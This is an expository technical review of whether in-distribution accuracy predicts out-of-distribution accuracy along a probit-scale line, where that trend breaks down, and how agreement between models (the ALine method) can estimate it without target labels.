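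Both papers link CLIP-style models' rise above the ImageNet line to training data. Fang and colleagues found that training data explains the rise, and Shi and colleagues found that the rise mostly disappears once the baseline accounts for training data. Someone who forecasts a CLIP-style model's out-of-distribution accuracy better than an ImageNet line does may therefore have shown only that they knew the model was trained on different data. A fair baseline would use reference models with the same training data, or a second in-distribution test. Both options require knowing what the training data were, and outsiders usually don't know this for commercial models.

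*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares image models and finds that 14 of the 15 with the highest OOD accuracy learned from images and language together. The best of them reached 87%, compared with 79% for the best model trained on a large dataset without labels or captions. The paper attributes part of this advantage to language. But these are raw OOD accuracies, not adjusted for ID accuracy, so they leave open whether the models are above the line.

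### Why the points might fall on a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model in which a line appears on the probit scale. The model has two equally common classes, whose inputs form Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier separates the clouds with a flat boundary. If the boundary is a distance m from each cloud's centre, the classifier's accuracy is Φ(m/σ), which is m/σ on the probit scale.

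The distribution shift multiplies the centres by α, displaces them by β along a random direction, and multiplies the spread by γ. Scaling the centres multiplies m by α, and scaling the spread divides the result by γ. The displacement hardly matters, because in a space with very many dimensions a random direction is almost always nearly parallel to the boundary. The shift therefore multiplies every classifier's probit accuracy by about α/γ, which is the slope of the line. The deviation from the line shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of dimensions.

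This explanation assumes that the classifiers are linear, that the clouds keep their shape, and that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier. Miller and colleagues tested the assumption about shape by adding two kinds of noise to CIFAR-10 images. R-squared was 0.93 when the noise varied in the same pattern as the images, which enlarges the cloud without changing its shape, and 0.44 when the noise was equal in every direction. Extra training data can lift a model above the line, perhaps because the data contain information about the shift, which would violate the assumption about direction.

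The model does not explain why all the fitted lines in the table above have negative intercepts. Its own line has an intercept of zero, so a classifier with 50% accuracy in distribution also has 50% accuracy out of distribution. The comparison is loose because the real tasks have more than two classes. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (2022) extends the theory to a wider range of linear models and shifts, but still for Gaussian data.

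Mania and Sra start from the observation that models make similar mistakes, and they assume nothing about the shape of the data. If a weaker model gets an image right, a stronger model usually does too. For every pair of the 66 ImageNet models, the chance that the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong was below 9%, and for about three-quarters of pairs it was below 5%.

Suppose three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each is right on every image that the weaker ones are. Then all three are right on 60% of images, only the better two on another 10%, and only the best on a further 10%. If a shift changes the frequency of both 10% groups by the same factor, the two gaps in accuracy stay equal to each other and the three models remain on a line. If the shift changes the three groups to 50%, 40% and 0% of images, the accuracies become 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle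 model is 20 percentage points above the line between the other two.

So the theory needs a second assumption, that the shift does not change the frequency of such groups too much. Mania and Sra calculate that some line passes within 4.2 points of all three models, given the amount of change they measured between ImageNet and its rebuilt version and a 5% limit on how often a weaker model is right where a stronger one is wrong. The real ImageNet models fit a line much more closely, so the theory explains why they roughly follow a line but not why the fit is so close. It also doesn't explain why models make similar mistakes. Mania and Sra guess that CLIP could leave the line because its mistakes differ from those of earlier models.

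A forecaster needs only ID data to check whether a model's mistakes are similar to those of the reference models. If the model often fails on images that weaker reference models get right, there is less reason to trust the line's forecast for it.

### Language and multimodal models

With language models, it is often unclear what to use as in-distribution accuracy, because outsiders can't draw a test set from training data they haven't seen, so they usually use a familiar benchmark instead. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) gives some support for this, since most of the leaderboard benchmarks it analyses measure a similar property. The clear exception is TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A line from accuracy on a general-knowledge benchmark to accuracy on that kind of test would probably fit poorly.

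The choice of reference models matters for language models too, as it did for CLIP. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) studied a related trend, between language models' losses (a measure of prediction error) on different datasets. The pretraining data determined the trend, while model size and architecture had limited effect.

Some researchers now take the link between ID and OOD accuracy for granted and remove its effect before looking for other patterns. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) asks whether a language model that does well on one OOD test set also does well on others. Comparing the OOD scores directly would mostly show that better models score higher on every test set, which the paper calls "trivial (and arguably uninteresting)". It therefore subtracts what ID performance predicts from each OOD score and compares the remainders. Anyone testing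 a claim to understand generalisation could likewise check whether the forecaster predicted the remainders.

Buchanan and colleagues recently fitted such a line to the unconverted scores of 19 agents on the repaired *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. However, a single line may not suit models of very different sizes. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) measured how consistently language models answered reworded versions of the same questions. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), more accurate models tended to be more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models, more accurate ones tended to be less consistent, with a correlation of -0.51. Consistency differs from accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time, but the result is still a reason to be wary of extending a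 line fitted to small models to large ones.

For models that handle both images and text, even the ID score depends on the prompt. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o scored 86.7% on ID images, and 74.9% and 58.9% on two sets of OOD images. When prompted to reason step by step, it scored 70.8% on the ID images. Each point on the plot therefore represents a model with a particular prompt, so the reference models should be tested with the same prompt as the model in question.

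A line is also of little use when the reference models have nearly equal ID scores. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tested four vision-language models on 2,000 questions. All four scored between 92.5% and 94.2% on clean inputs, but between 41.3% and 59.9% under stress, such as blurred pictures and misleading documents. Sampling error alone makes each clean score uncertain by about a point either way, so the clean scores could give little indication of which model would do best under stress. Scores will be this close more often as models approach the top of a benchmark, which gives a forecaster who knows something else about the models a real chance to beat the line.

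*Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) scores how faithfully each step of a model's reasoning reflects what the model was shown, and compares this score with how much accuracy the model keeps on OOD data. Across eight models and three benchmarks the correlation was 0.83, and it was still 0.68 after controlling for accuracy. Between models whose accuracies were within 1% of each other, the one with the higher score lost 4–7% less under the shift. However, the 24 data points come from only eight models, and the researchers found the correlation in results they already had. A stricter test would fix the relationship between score and retained accuracy now, then use it to predict how far above or below the line new models will fall.

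## Where the line bends, splits or reverses

On shifts like the one to the rebuilt CIFAR-10, a line through the reference models predicts OOD accuracy to within a point or two. On other shifts, the reference models form no line, two lines, a curve or a line that slopes downwards. A forecaster who assumes a rising straight line on these shifts can be badly wrong, and a judge who uses that line as the baseline has chosen one that is too easy to beat.

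### No line

The clearest case is Camelyon17, the WILDS dataset of hospital slides. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from chance to 95% on slides from the new hospital. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and scan tissue. ID slides have familiar stains, so ID accuracy does little to predict which models will be accurate on slides with new ones.

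Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, but OOD accuracy still varied widely, so chance differences between runs can't fully explain the spread. Starting from networks pretrained on ImageNet did not tighten the relationship. Strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced the spread but did not remove it.

They also suspected that slides from one hospital are so alike that a large test set contains few distinct examples. To check this on CIFAR-10, they made repetitive datasets from altered copies of a few images. Repetition in the test set made OOD accuracy much more variable than repetition in the training set did. If Camelyon17 has the same problem, some of the spread comes from a small effective sample and would not recur at a third hospital.

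Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, attribute such vertical strips of points to underspecification, meaning that several features of the training data predict the ID answers equally well and nothing in training determines which one a model will use. They also describe a horizontal strip, where the shift is so severe that every model does badly.

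### Two lines

iWildCam, also from WILDS, asks models to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras, and the target data come from cameras that are not in the training set. Miller and colleagues found that 66 models pretrained on ImageNet followed one line, with an R-squared of 0.881, and 63 models trained from scratch followed another, with an R-squared of only 0.536. The trend for pretrained models also depended on weight decay, a training setting that penalises large weights.

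The same kind of pretraining left models on the ordinary line for CIFAR-10.2 and for the satellite images. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's variety of camera angles helps models with photos from new wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead. A forecaster would have had trouble predicting this.

Models can also deviate from the line when they have had no training on the ID data. Miller and colleagues had ImageNet models choose among the CIFAR-10 categories without further training. These models formed a separate line, closer to the no-change forecast but still below it. Their training gave them no advantage on the original CIFAR-10 images over the rebuilt set, so the remaining drop in accuracy supports Recht and colleagues' explanation that the new images are harder.

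### A curve

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied shifts that change only the proportions of two subgroups. For each dataset they trained 500 models on a mixture of 90% majority and 10% minority examples, then tested them on an even mixture. The accuracies follow directly from the mixtures:

- ID accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy
- OOD accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy

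Suppose the majority group makes up 90% of the ID test set and 50% of the OOD test set. One model gets 90% of the majority and 60% of the minority right, and another gets 95% and 45%. The second model has higher ID accuracy (90% against 87%) but lower OOD accuracy (70% against 75%). With these mixtures, ID accuracy rises and OOD accuracy falls whenever minority accuracy drops by between one and nine times as many points as majority accuracy gains.

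Liang and colleagues plotted models' minority accuracy against their majority accuracy. The points fell close to a single crescent-shaped curve, which the researchers call a "moon shape". In some datasets with spurious correlations, minority accuracy fell over part of the curve as majority accuracy rose, then rose with it. The curve appeared across architectures and training lengths, and in models trained with three methods designed to cope with distribution shift.

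The probit scale straightened the curve for the three datasets without a spurious correlation, but not for the three with one. To test whether the correlation was the cause, Liang and colleagues had models sort pictures of birds, planes, horses and cars into "air" and "land". They varied how often vehicles appeared in one class and animals in the other, while keeping the numbers of images, vehicles and animals fixed. The trend curved more as the correlation grew stronger.

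A straight line tends to overestimate OOD accuracy on such shifts. But the points lie close to a curve, so a forecaster with suitable reference models can fit that curve instead and still have a simple baseline.

### A reversed line

Teney and colleagues found that ID and OOD accuracy can move in opposite directions even on Camelyon17, where earlier plots showed no clear pattern. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten seeds for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all of the networks, longer retraining raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy.

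The ID accuracies of these 1,000 models covered a narrow range. To widen it, the researchers trained 24 copies of the last layer at a time, penalising any two copies that were sensitive to the same features. Across the resulting models, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell. Few developers would train models this way, so the result shows that this pattern is possible for this type of network, not that it would appear in a typical set of reference models.

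A study can easily miss the reversal. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained normally for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, they got a vertical strip. They criticise studies that tune every model for the highest ID accuracy and then look for a trend. In one such study, the researchers reported no correlation between ID and OOD performance, but all their methods had reached 98–99% ID accuracy, which left almost no range for a trend to appear.

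On five further datasets, Teney and colleagues found some inverse correlation in four:

- It was clear when models sorted scientific abstracts from a later period, and on the photographs of waterbirds and landbirds.
- On toxic comments it was pronounced when the researchers fine-tuned the whole language model, but minimal when they trained only a final layer.
- On yearbook portraits from different periods it was small and appeared only among the most accurate models.
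- On hospital readmission records, ID and OOD accuracy mostly rose together.

Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common reversals are. They suggest, informally, that small shifts give a rising line, larger ones a vertical strip or a falling line, and extreme ones a flat line near the bottom. They reason that larger shifts involve more features that helped in training but mislead afterwards. They also prove for a simple linear model that adding one such feature lowers the ID error and raises the OOD error, provided that feature's relationship to the answer changes enough.

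### How memorised mistakes can reverse the trend

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, describe a way for reversal to arise from wrong labels in the training data:

1. Some training labels are wrong, and the developer trains the model until it fits all of them.
2. The features that determine the true answer cannot account for the wrong labels. The model therefore fits those labels with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task.
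3. On new ID data the nuisance features vary much as before, and their effects largely cancel out. ID accuracy stays high.
4. A distribution shift moves many nuisance features at once. If it moves them against the model's weights, their effects add up and can outweigh the true features, so OOD accuracy falls.
5. A larger training set improves the model's grasp of the true features, which raises ID accuracy. It also contains more wrong labels, so the model relies on more nuisance features and OOD accuracy falls further.

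Spurious features can make this worse. Models often learn them first because they are simple, then treat the harder, genuine features much like nuisance features.

The first experiment used Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is a spurious clue to the label. The researchers trained networks of different widths to tell whether a digit was below 5, continuing until the networks made no errors on the training set. They then tested the networks on digits whose colour was less closely tied to the label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.

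In the second experiment, Sanyal and colleagues trained about 400 networks on satellite images from FMoW, the WILDS dataset whose target images come from later years. They selected the training images so that 90% followed a fixed pairing of world region and label, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5.

| Training labels | Region paired with label? | Did the networks fit every training label? | Trend between ID and OOD accuracy |
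|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Yes | Yes | Falling |
| No added noise | Yes | Yes | Rising |
| Noisy | Yes | No | Rising, but weaker |
| Noisy | No | Not specified | Almost none |

The third row includes networks that the researchers stopped training early, as well as smaller and more strongly regularised ones. A positive trend therefore returned when the networks did not memorise the noise. The reversal in this experiment required both noise and the spurious correlation. But this much noise is extreme, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary datasets cause a reversal.

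Sanyal and colleagues also prove a theorem for linear classifiers. It assumes that the true and nuisance features are separate and that the shift changes only the nuisance features. It then sets three conditions on the trained model:

- Each nuisance feature that the model uses has a weight above some minimum and below some maximum.
- On average, the shift pushes those features in the direction opposite to their weights.
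- The model's scores for the inputs concerned are close enough to the decision boundary for that push to carry them across.

Under these conditions, the shift changes the model's answer with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ). Γ grows with the number of nuisance features in use and with their minimum weight. If Γ is 3, the probability is at least 95%.

The second condition is the most open to doubt. Sanyal and colleagues built the shift in their simulations from the trained model's own weights, pushing each nuisance feature the wrong way. Miller and colleagues had already noted that the straight line can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift. Sanyal and colleagues reply that a shift is very unlikely to be exactly at right angles to the weights, and that slight misalignment is enough. However, the reversal in their simulation appeared when the shift was within 45 degrees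 of directly opposing the weights, and the trend became more positive as the angle grew. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the weights. The theorem is more convincing for shifts that weaken or reverse a spurious correlation, because those shifts push against features that the models have learned to use.

### Why a clean line can be a bad sign

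Researchers use many of the same benchmarks to test whether models avoid relying on spurious correlations. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark is unsuitable for this if ID and OOD accuracy have a strong positive correlation on it. If the shift made a spurious feature misleading, models that relied on that feature would gain ID accuracy and lose OOD accuracy, and the correlation would disappear.

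Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them. If the new photographs also show cows on grass, the model will do well, and the benchmark will not reveal that it relies on the grass.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading benchmarks and found that most still show a rising line. They recommend looking for natural events, like a pandemic, that change such correlations. The line still forecasts just as well on the benchmarks where it holds, but their argument means that accurate forecasts there are poor evidence that someone knows which shortcuts a model has learned.

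The line can also rise for a whole dataset but fall for part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which target examples each model got right. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a set of examples on which the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is as low as possible. For each dataset, the table gives the largest set they found with a clearly negative correlation, using -0.3 as the cut-off.

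| Target data | Models | All examples | Largest reversed set | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs from different collections) | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
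| PACS (sketches of objects) | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all examples and -0.60 over the selected 55,000. On Terra Incognita, it fell from 0.89 over all examples to -0.77 over a selected set of up to 1,000.

A search through so many examples could find a reversal by chance, so the researchers measured the correlations on models they had not used in the search. The reversal also appeared, though at a different strength, when the two groups of models had different architectures. Random sets of examples kept the positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. In the X-ray data, models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest area.

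Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a positive correlation can be an artefact of averaging. But their correlations for whole datasets were weaker than the best ones in the previous section. A correlation of 0.86 corresponds to an R-squared of 0.74, compared with 0.99 or more for the rebuilt CIFAR-10. The result is therefore weaker evidence about shifts where the line is very tight. It also did not hold for vision-language models used without further training, whose correlations on the selected examples ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness, because those models either had no training on the ID data or may have seen all of it, including the target examples.

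Others hold that a correlation is not spurious if it helps across a whole new dataset. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues answer that a bias such as the association between gender and occupation can be common in both training and test data and still harm the people it misdescribes. Which view matters to a forecaster depends on the claim, because the line for the whole dataset is the right baseline for forecasting average accuracy but not for a forecast about one group of patients.

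### Checking the line before using it

Each failure leaves signs in a plot of the reference models on the probit scale.

| Failure | What to look for | Better baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No line | Models with nearly equal ID accuracy, including copies with different seeds, have very different OOD accuracy | The average OOD accuracy of similar models, with its typical error |
| Two lines | Points separate by pretraining or training settings | A line fitted only to models trained like the one in question |
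| Curve | Models in the middle of the range lie on one side of the line, and the strongest and weakest on the other | A curve, or a separate forecast for each subgroup |
| Reversed line | Within one training run, OOD accuracy falls while ID accuracy rises | A falling line, fitted to models that include early checkpoints and lower ID scores |
| Hidden reversal | The slope changes sign between subgroups of the target data | A separate line for each subgroup |

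These checks require labelled target data. Without labels, a forecaster can still check whether the training data contain a known shortcut or many wrong labels, and whether the model has memorised them. The forecaster can also measure agreement between models, but Liang and colleagues found that the resulting forecasts are too high when there is a spurious correlation.

Forecasters have the most room to show understanding on shifts where the line fails. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10, the line is so accurate that they can barely improve on it. But on Camelyon17, two models with 95% ID accuracy might score 50% and 95% at the new hospital. Any rule based on ID accuracy alone would give both the same forecast, so its average error on the pair would be at least 22.5 points. A forecaster who could tell from the models' internal workings which one depends on the colour of the stain would do far better.

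However, beating a rising line is weak evidence of understanding when the line fails in a regular way. In the satellite experiment, a forecaster could have predicted that, among the networks that had memorised the noisy labels, those with the highest ID accuracy would tend to do worst on later images. That forecast would easily beat a rising line, but a falling line fitted to the other networks would have given much the same answer.

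## Estimating the line from agreement between models

Without labels for the target data, a forecaster can't fit a line through the reference models' accuracies, but can still measure agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer. For many neural networks, the line relating ID to OOD agreement is almost the same as the line relating ID to OOD accuracy, so the forecaster can estimate the accuracy line from unlabelled inputs alone.

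### Disagreement as an estimate of error

The method grew out of a simpler finding about ID data. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on the same images, changing only the starting weights or the order of the images. The two networks disagreed on about as many new images as each got wrong.

This is surprising, because two networks that each get 20% of images wrong could disagree on from 0% of images, if they make identical mistakes, to 40%, if their mistakes never overlap. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, networks that differed only in their starting weights had an average error of 33.7% and an average disagreement of 30.7%. For networks trained on different images, the figures were 34.1% and 35.4%.

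Jiang and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate equals the error rate, on average over training runs, if the ensemble is calibrated. The ensemble is the collection of all networks that the training procedure could produce, and its confidence in an answer is the share of them that give it. Suppose a task has two answers, "cat" and "dog", and 80% of the networks call each picture in some group a cat. Two networks picked at random disagree on each of these pictures with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of the pictures in the group show cats. A random network gets 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs wrong, so its error rate on the group is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, also 32%. The same calculation works at every level of confidence.

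If only 60% of those pictures showed cats, the error rate would be 44%, but the networks would still disagree on 32%. Disagreement therefore underestimates error when the ensemble is overconfident, and distribution shifts often make models overconfident. Jiang and colleagues tested networks on PACS, which shows the same seven kinds of object in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs.

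Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that ensembles become less calibrated as their members disagree more, and high disagreement is when a forecaster most needs the estimate. They also point out that the reasoning is circular, because checking calibration on the target data requires the labels that the method was supposed to replace. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this as a caveat.

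Agreement can still rank models well by accuracy when calibration fails. Yu and colleagues found that calibration was much worse on a set of artistic renditions of ImageNet objects and on RxRx1, a set of cell images from different experimental batches, than on ImageNet itself. The rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was still 0.926 on the renditions and 0.979 on the cell images. However, a good ranking doesn't guarantee that agreement is close to accuracy. When Baek and colleagues used agreement directly to forecast accuracy on RxRx1, with a different set of models, the MAE was 8.69 points.

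### Agreement on the line

Baek and colleagues found a way to use agreement that does not require it to equal accuracy. They compared pairs of neural networks, often with different architectures, on more than 20 distribution shifts and observed three properties:

- When ID and OOD accuracy lie close to a straight line on the probit scale, ID and OOD agreement do too.
- The two lines then have almost the same slope and intercept.
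- When the accuracies do not lie close to a line, neither do the agreements.

The last two columns below give each line's forecast for a hypothetical model with 95% ID accuracy, calculated from the published slopes and intercepts.

| Target data | R-squared, accuracy | R-squared, agreement | Forecast from accuracy line | Forecast from agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 87.9% | 88.6% |
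| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 83.6% | 87.6% |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 87.4% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.974 | 0.974 | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 0.998 | 0.995 | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.738 | 0.424 | – | – |
| Hospital slides (Camelyon17) | 0.263 | 0.226 | – | – |

The agreement line gives the higher forecast on all six shifts where the lines fit well. The two forecasts differ by 1.3 points or less on five of them but by 4.0 points on CIFAR-10.2, the only one where the slopes differ by more than chance would explain. A forecaster without labels would have had no warning of this larger gap, because the agreements on CIFAR-10.2 fit their own line very closely.

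The method can still work when agreement is higher or lower than accuracy. If agreement and accuracy follow the same line, then, ignoring the probit scale, the gap between them on OOD data is the slope times the gap on ID data. A forecaster has ID labels and can measure the ID gap, so mistakes that the models already share on ID data do little harm. The forecast goes wrong when the shift makes the models share more of their mistakes than the line implies.

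The match between the two lines seems to be specific to neural networks. Baek and colleagues also tested random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods. For these models, agreement often lay on a line, but usually not the same line as accuracy.

### How to compute the forecast

Baek and colleagues give two versions of the method. The simpler one, ALine-S, works as follows:

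1. Collect several neural networks trained on the same ID data, including the model in question.
2. Run all of them on a labelled ID test set and on the unlabelled target inputs.
3. For every pair of models, calculate the share of ID inputs and the share of target inputs on which the two give the same answer. Ten models make 45 pairs.
4. Convert these shares to the probit scale and fit a straight line from ID to OOD agreement by least squares.
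5. Use this line to forecast the model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy, exactly as with a line fitted to accuracies.

Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of ID inputs and 80% of target inputs, and another pair agrees on 95% and 88%. On the probit scale, these points are (1.282, 0.842) and (1.645, 1.175). The line through them has a slope of 0.918 and an intercept of -0.334. For a model with 93% ID accuracy, or 1.476 on the probit scale, the predicted target accuracy is Φ(0.918 × 1.476 - 0.334) = 84.6%. A real fit would use many more pairs.

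ALine-S uses the model's own answers on the target data only as part of the fit. The second version, ALine-D, uses them directly. For each pair of models, it estimates their average OOD accuracy on the probit scale as

OOD agreement + slope × (average ID accuracy − ID agreement),

with every term on the probit scale. Each pair gives one equation with two unknowns, the OOD accuracies of its two models. With at least three models there are enough equations to solve for every model's accuracy by least squares.

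For example, suppose two models have ID accuracies of 93% and 91% and agree on 90% of ID inputs. The line above predicts 80% agreement on target inputs, but they agree on only 76%. ALine-S does not account for this shortfall and estimates their average OOD accuracy at about 83%. ALine-D uses the same slope but includes the shortfall, which lowers the estimate to about 79%.

Neither version needs many models. Baek and colleagues found that fewer than 15 were usually enough, and with three models the error on ImageNetV2 was about 2.5 points. The models can even be copies of one network saved during a single training run. With these, ALine-D had an MAE of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2. A developer who has kept such copies can compute the baseline without training more models.

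### How accurate the forecasts are

Baek and colleagues compared both versions with four other methods that need no target labels. Three use the model's confidence: average thresholded confidence (ATC), average confidence, and a form of difference of confidences (DoC). The fourth uses a pair's agreement directly as the forecast of its accuracy. The figures are MAEs in percentage points.

| Target data | ALine-D | ATC | ALine-S | Agreement alone | DoC | Average confidence |
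|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.17 | 5.98 | 3.87 | 4.51 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 3.93 | 5.42 | 7.64 | 8.23 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 2.08 | 6.70 | 11.50 | 66.2 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.45 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 3.47 | 3.93 | 4.47 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 1.32 | 1.31 | 1.97 | 2.57 | 5.49 | 5.94 |
| CIFAR-10 with altered colour saturation | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 4.14 | 1.51 | 2.03 |
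| Satellite images (FMoW) | 1.30 | 1.53 | 1.44 | 8.99 | 2.60 | 2.89 |
| Cell images (RxRx1) | 0.27 | 2.97 | 0.52 | 8.69 | 0.75 | 2.46 |
| Hospital slides (Camelyon17) | 5.47 | 11.93 | 8.31 | 6.79 | 13.57 | 13.30 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 4.95 | 12.12 | 6.01 | 7.35 | 5.02 | 4.46 |

ALine-D has the lowest error on seven of the ten shifts. ATC is clearly better on ImageNetV2 and ties with ALine-D on snow, and average confidence is slightly better on the wildlife cameras. ATC needs no other models, and on several shifts it is only a fraction of a point behind ALine-D. In this comparison, ATC is weakest on models with low OOD accuracy, for which ALine-D remains accurate.

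The MAE of 1.11 points on CIFAR-10.1 is close to the one-point limit that Miller and colleagues conjecture for the line fitted with labels. Someone with no labels and no insight into a model can therefore predict its accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 about as well as anyone could expect to.

### Checking the forecast without labels

The third property lets a forecaster check the method without labels. If the agreements do not fall on a line, the accuracies probably don't either, and the forecaster should not trust the result. On Camelyon17 the R-squared was 0.226 for agreement and 0.263 for accuracy, so a forecaster could have seen from the unlabelled slides alone that the line was unreliable.

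This matters because a judge has to choose a baseline before seeing the results. The judge can run the check on the target inputs in advance and switch to another rule if it fails. A forecaster with only unlabelled inputs could also have computed the agreement line, but not the accuracy line.

A failed check is more informative than a passed one, because agreement does not depend on the labels. If a hospital adopted a stricter definition of a tumour but its slides looked the same, every pair of models would agree as often on the new slides as on the old. The agreements would lie perfectly on the no-change line, and the method would forecast none of the drop in accuracy.

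Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, found that disagreement followed a line but error showed no clear trend on Camelyon17 and on a corrupted version of a small ImageNet. They used simplified networks in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the last layer learns. They attribute the difference between disagreement and error to a change in how the labels relate to the images. Baek and colleagues' ordinary networks did not pass the check on Camelyon17, so the result may depend on the type of model. Lee and colleagues also measured disagreement differently, as the average squared difference between two models' numerical outputs.

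Their theory covers the same simplified networks with Gaussian inputs. When a network has more random features than training examples and is trained without a penalty on large weights, disagreement between networks with different random first layers lies exactly on a line. This line has the same slope as the line for error but can have a different intercept, which would make the agreement forecasts all wrong in the same direction. With a penalty on large weights, the relationship is only approximate. If two networks have the same first layer and differ only in their training examples, their disagreements do not lie on a line at all.

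### Fine-tuned foundation models

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data, and fine-tune it briefly for a particular task. Copies fine-tuned from the same foundation model start with the same weights and barely move away from them, so they may make the same mistakes on new data. Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested three ways of making the copies differ:

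- giving the final layer different random starting weights;
- showing each copy the same training examples in a different order;
- training each copy on a different random 10% of the examples.

The table gives the errors of ALine-D as a percentage of the true score, so an error of 10% on a true accuracy of 50% is 5 percentage points.

| Foundation model and target data | Random final layer | Different order | Different examples |
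|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Language model, questions about Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Language model, questions about Reddit posts | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| Language model, logical relations between sentences | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

Random final layers worked best in all four cases, giving an agreement line with roughly the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line. With the other two methods, agreement fell much less than accuracy under the shift, so forecasts from the line were too high. Networks trained from scratch for many passes through the data did not have this problem, whichever source of randomness the researchers used. Saxena and colleagues offer no theory for the difference. One plausible reason is that brief fine-tuning leaves part of the random starting weights in place, so the copies still differ.

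The self-check would not have caught the bad forecasts. Saxena and colleagues repeated the CLIP experiment with 16 combinations of training settings, and the R-squared for agreement was between 0.97 and 0.99 for all three sources of randomness. The agreements always formed a tight line, but it was the right line only when the randomness came from the final layers. A judge who sees a high R-squared should therefore also ask how the reference models differ.

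Random final layers are not always necessary. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write its answers instead of marking them in a passage, all three methods worked about equally well. On the sentence task, when they trained only the final layer of a medium-sized GPT-2, using different examples gave a slightly lower error (5.3%) than using random final layers (5.9%).

On language tasks, forecasters can also combine different foundation models. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned eleven models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families, and all of them followed the same accuracy line, which the agreement line matched. For questions about Amazon reviews, the relative error was 3.6% for ALine-D, 7.3% for DoC and 24.4% for ATC. These errors are not fully comparable, because the confidence methods, DoC and ATC, were used to forecast a stricter score that gives no credit for partly correct answers. On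 new Wikipedia articles, ATC was slightly better than ALine-D, with an error of 5.2% compared with 6.3%.

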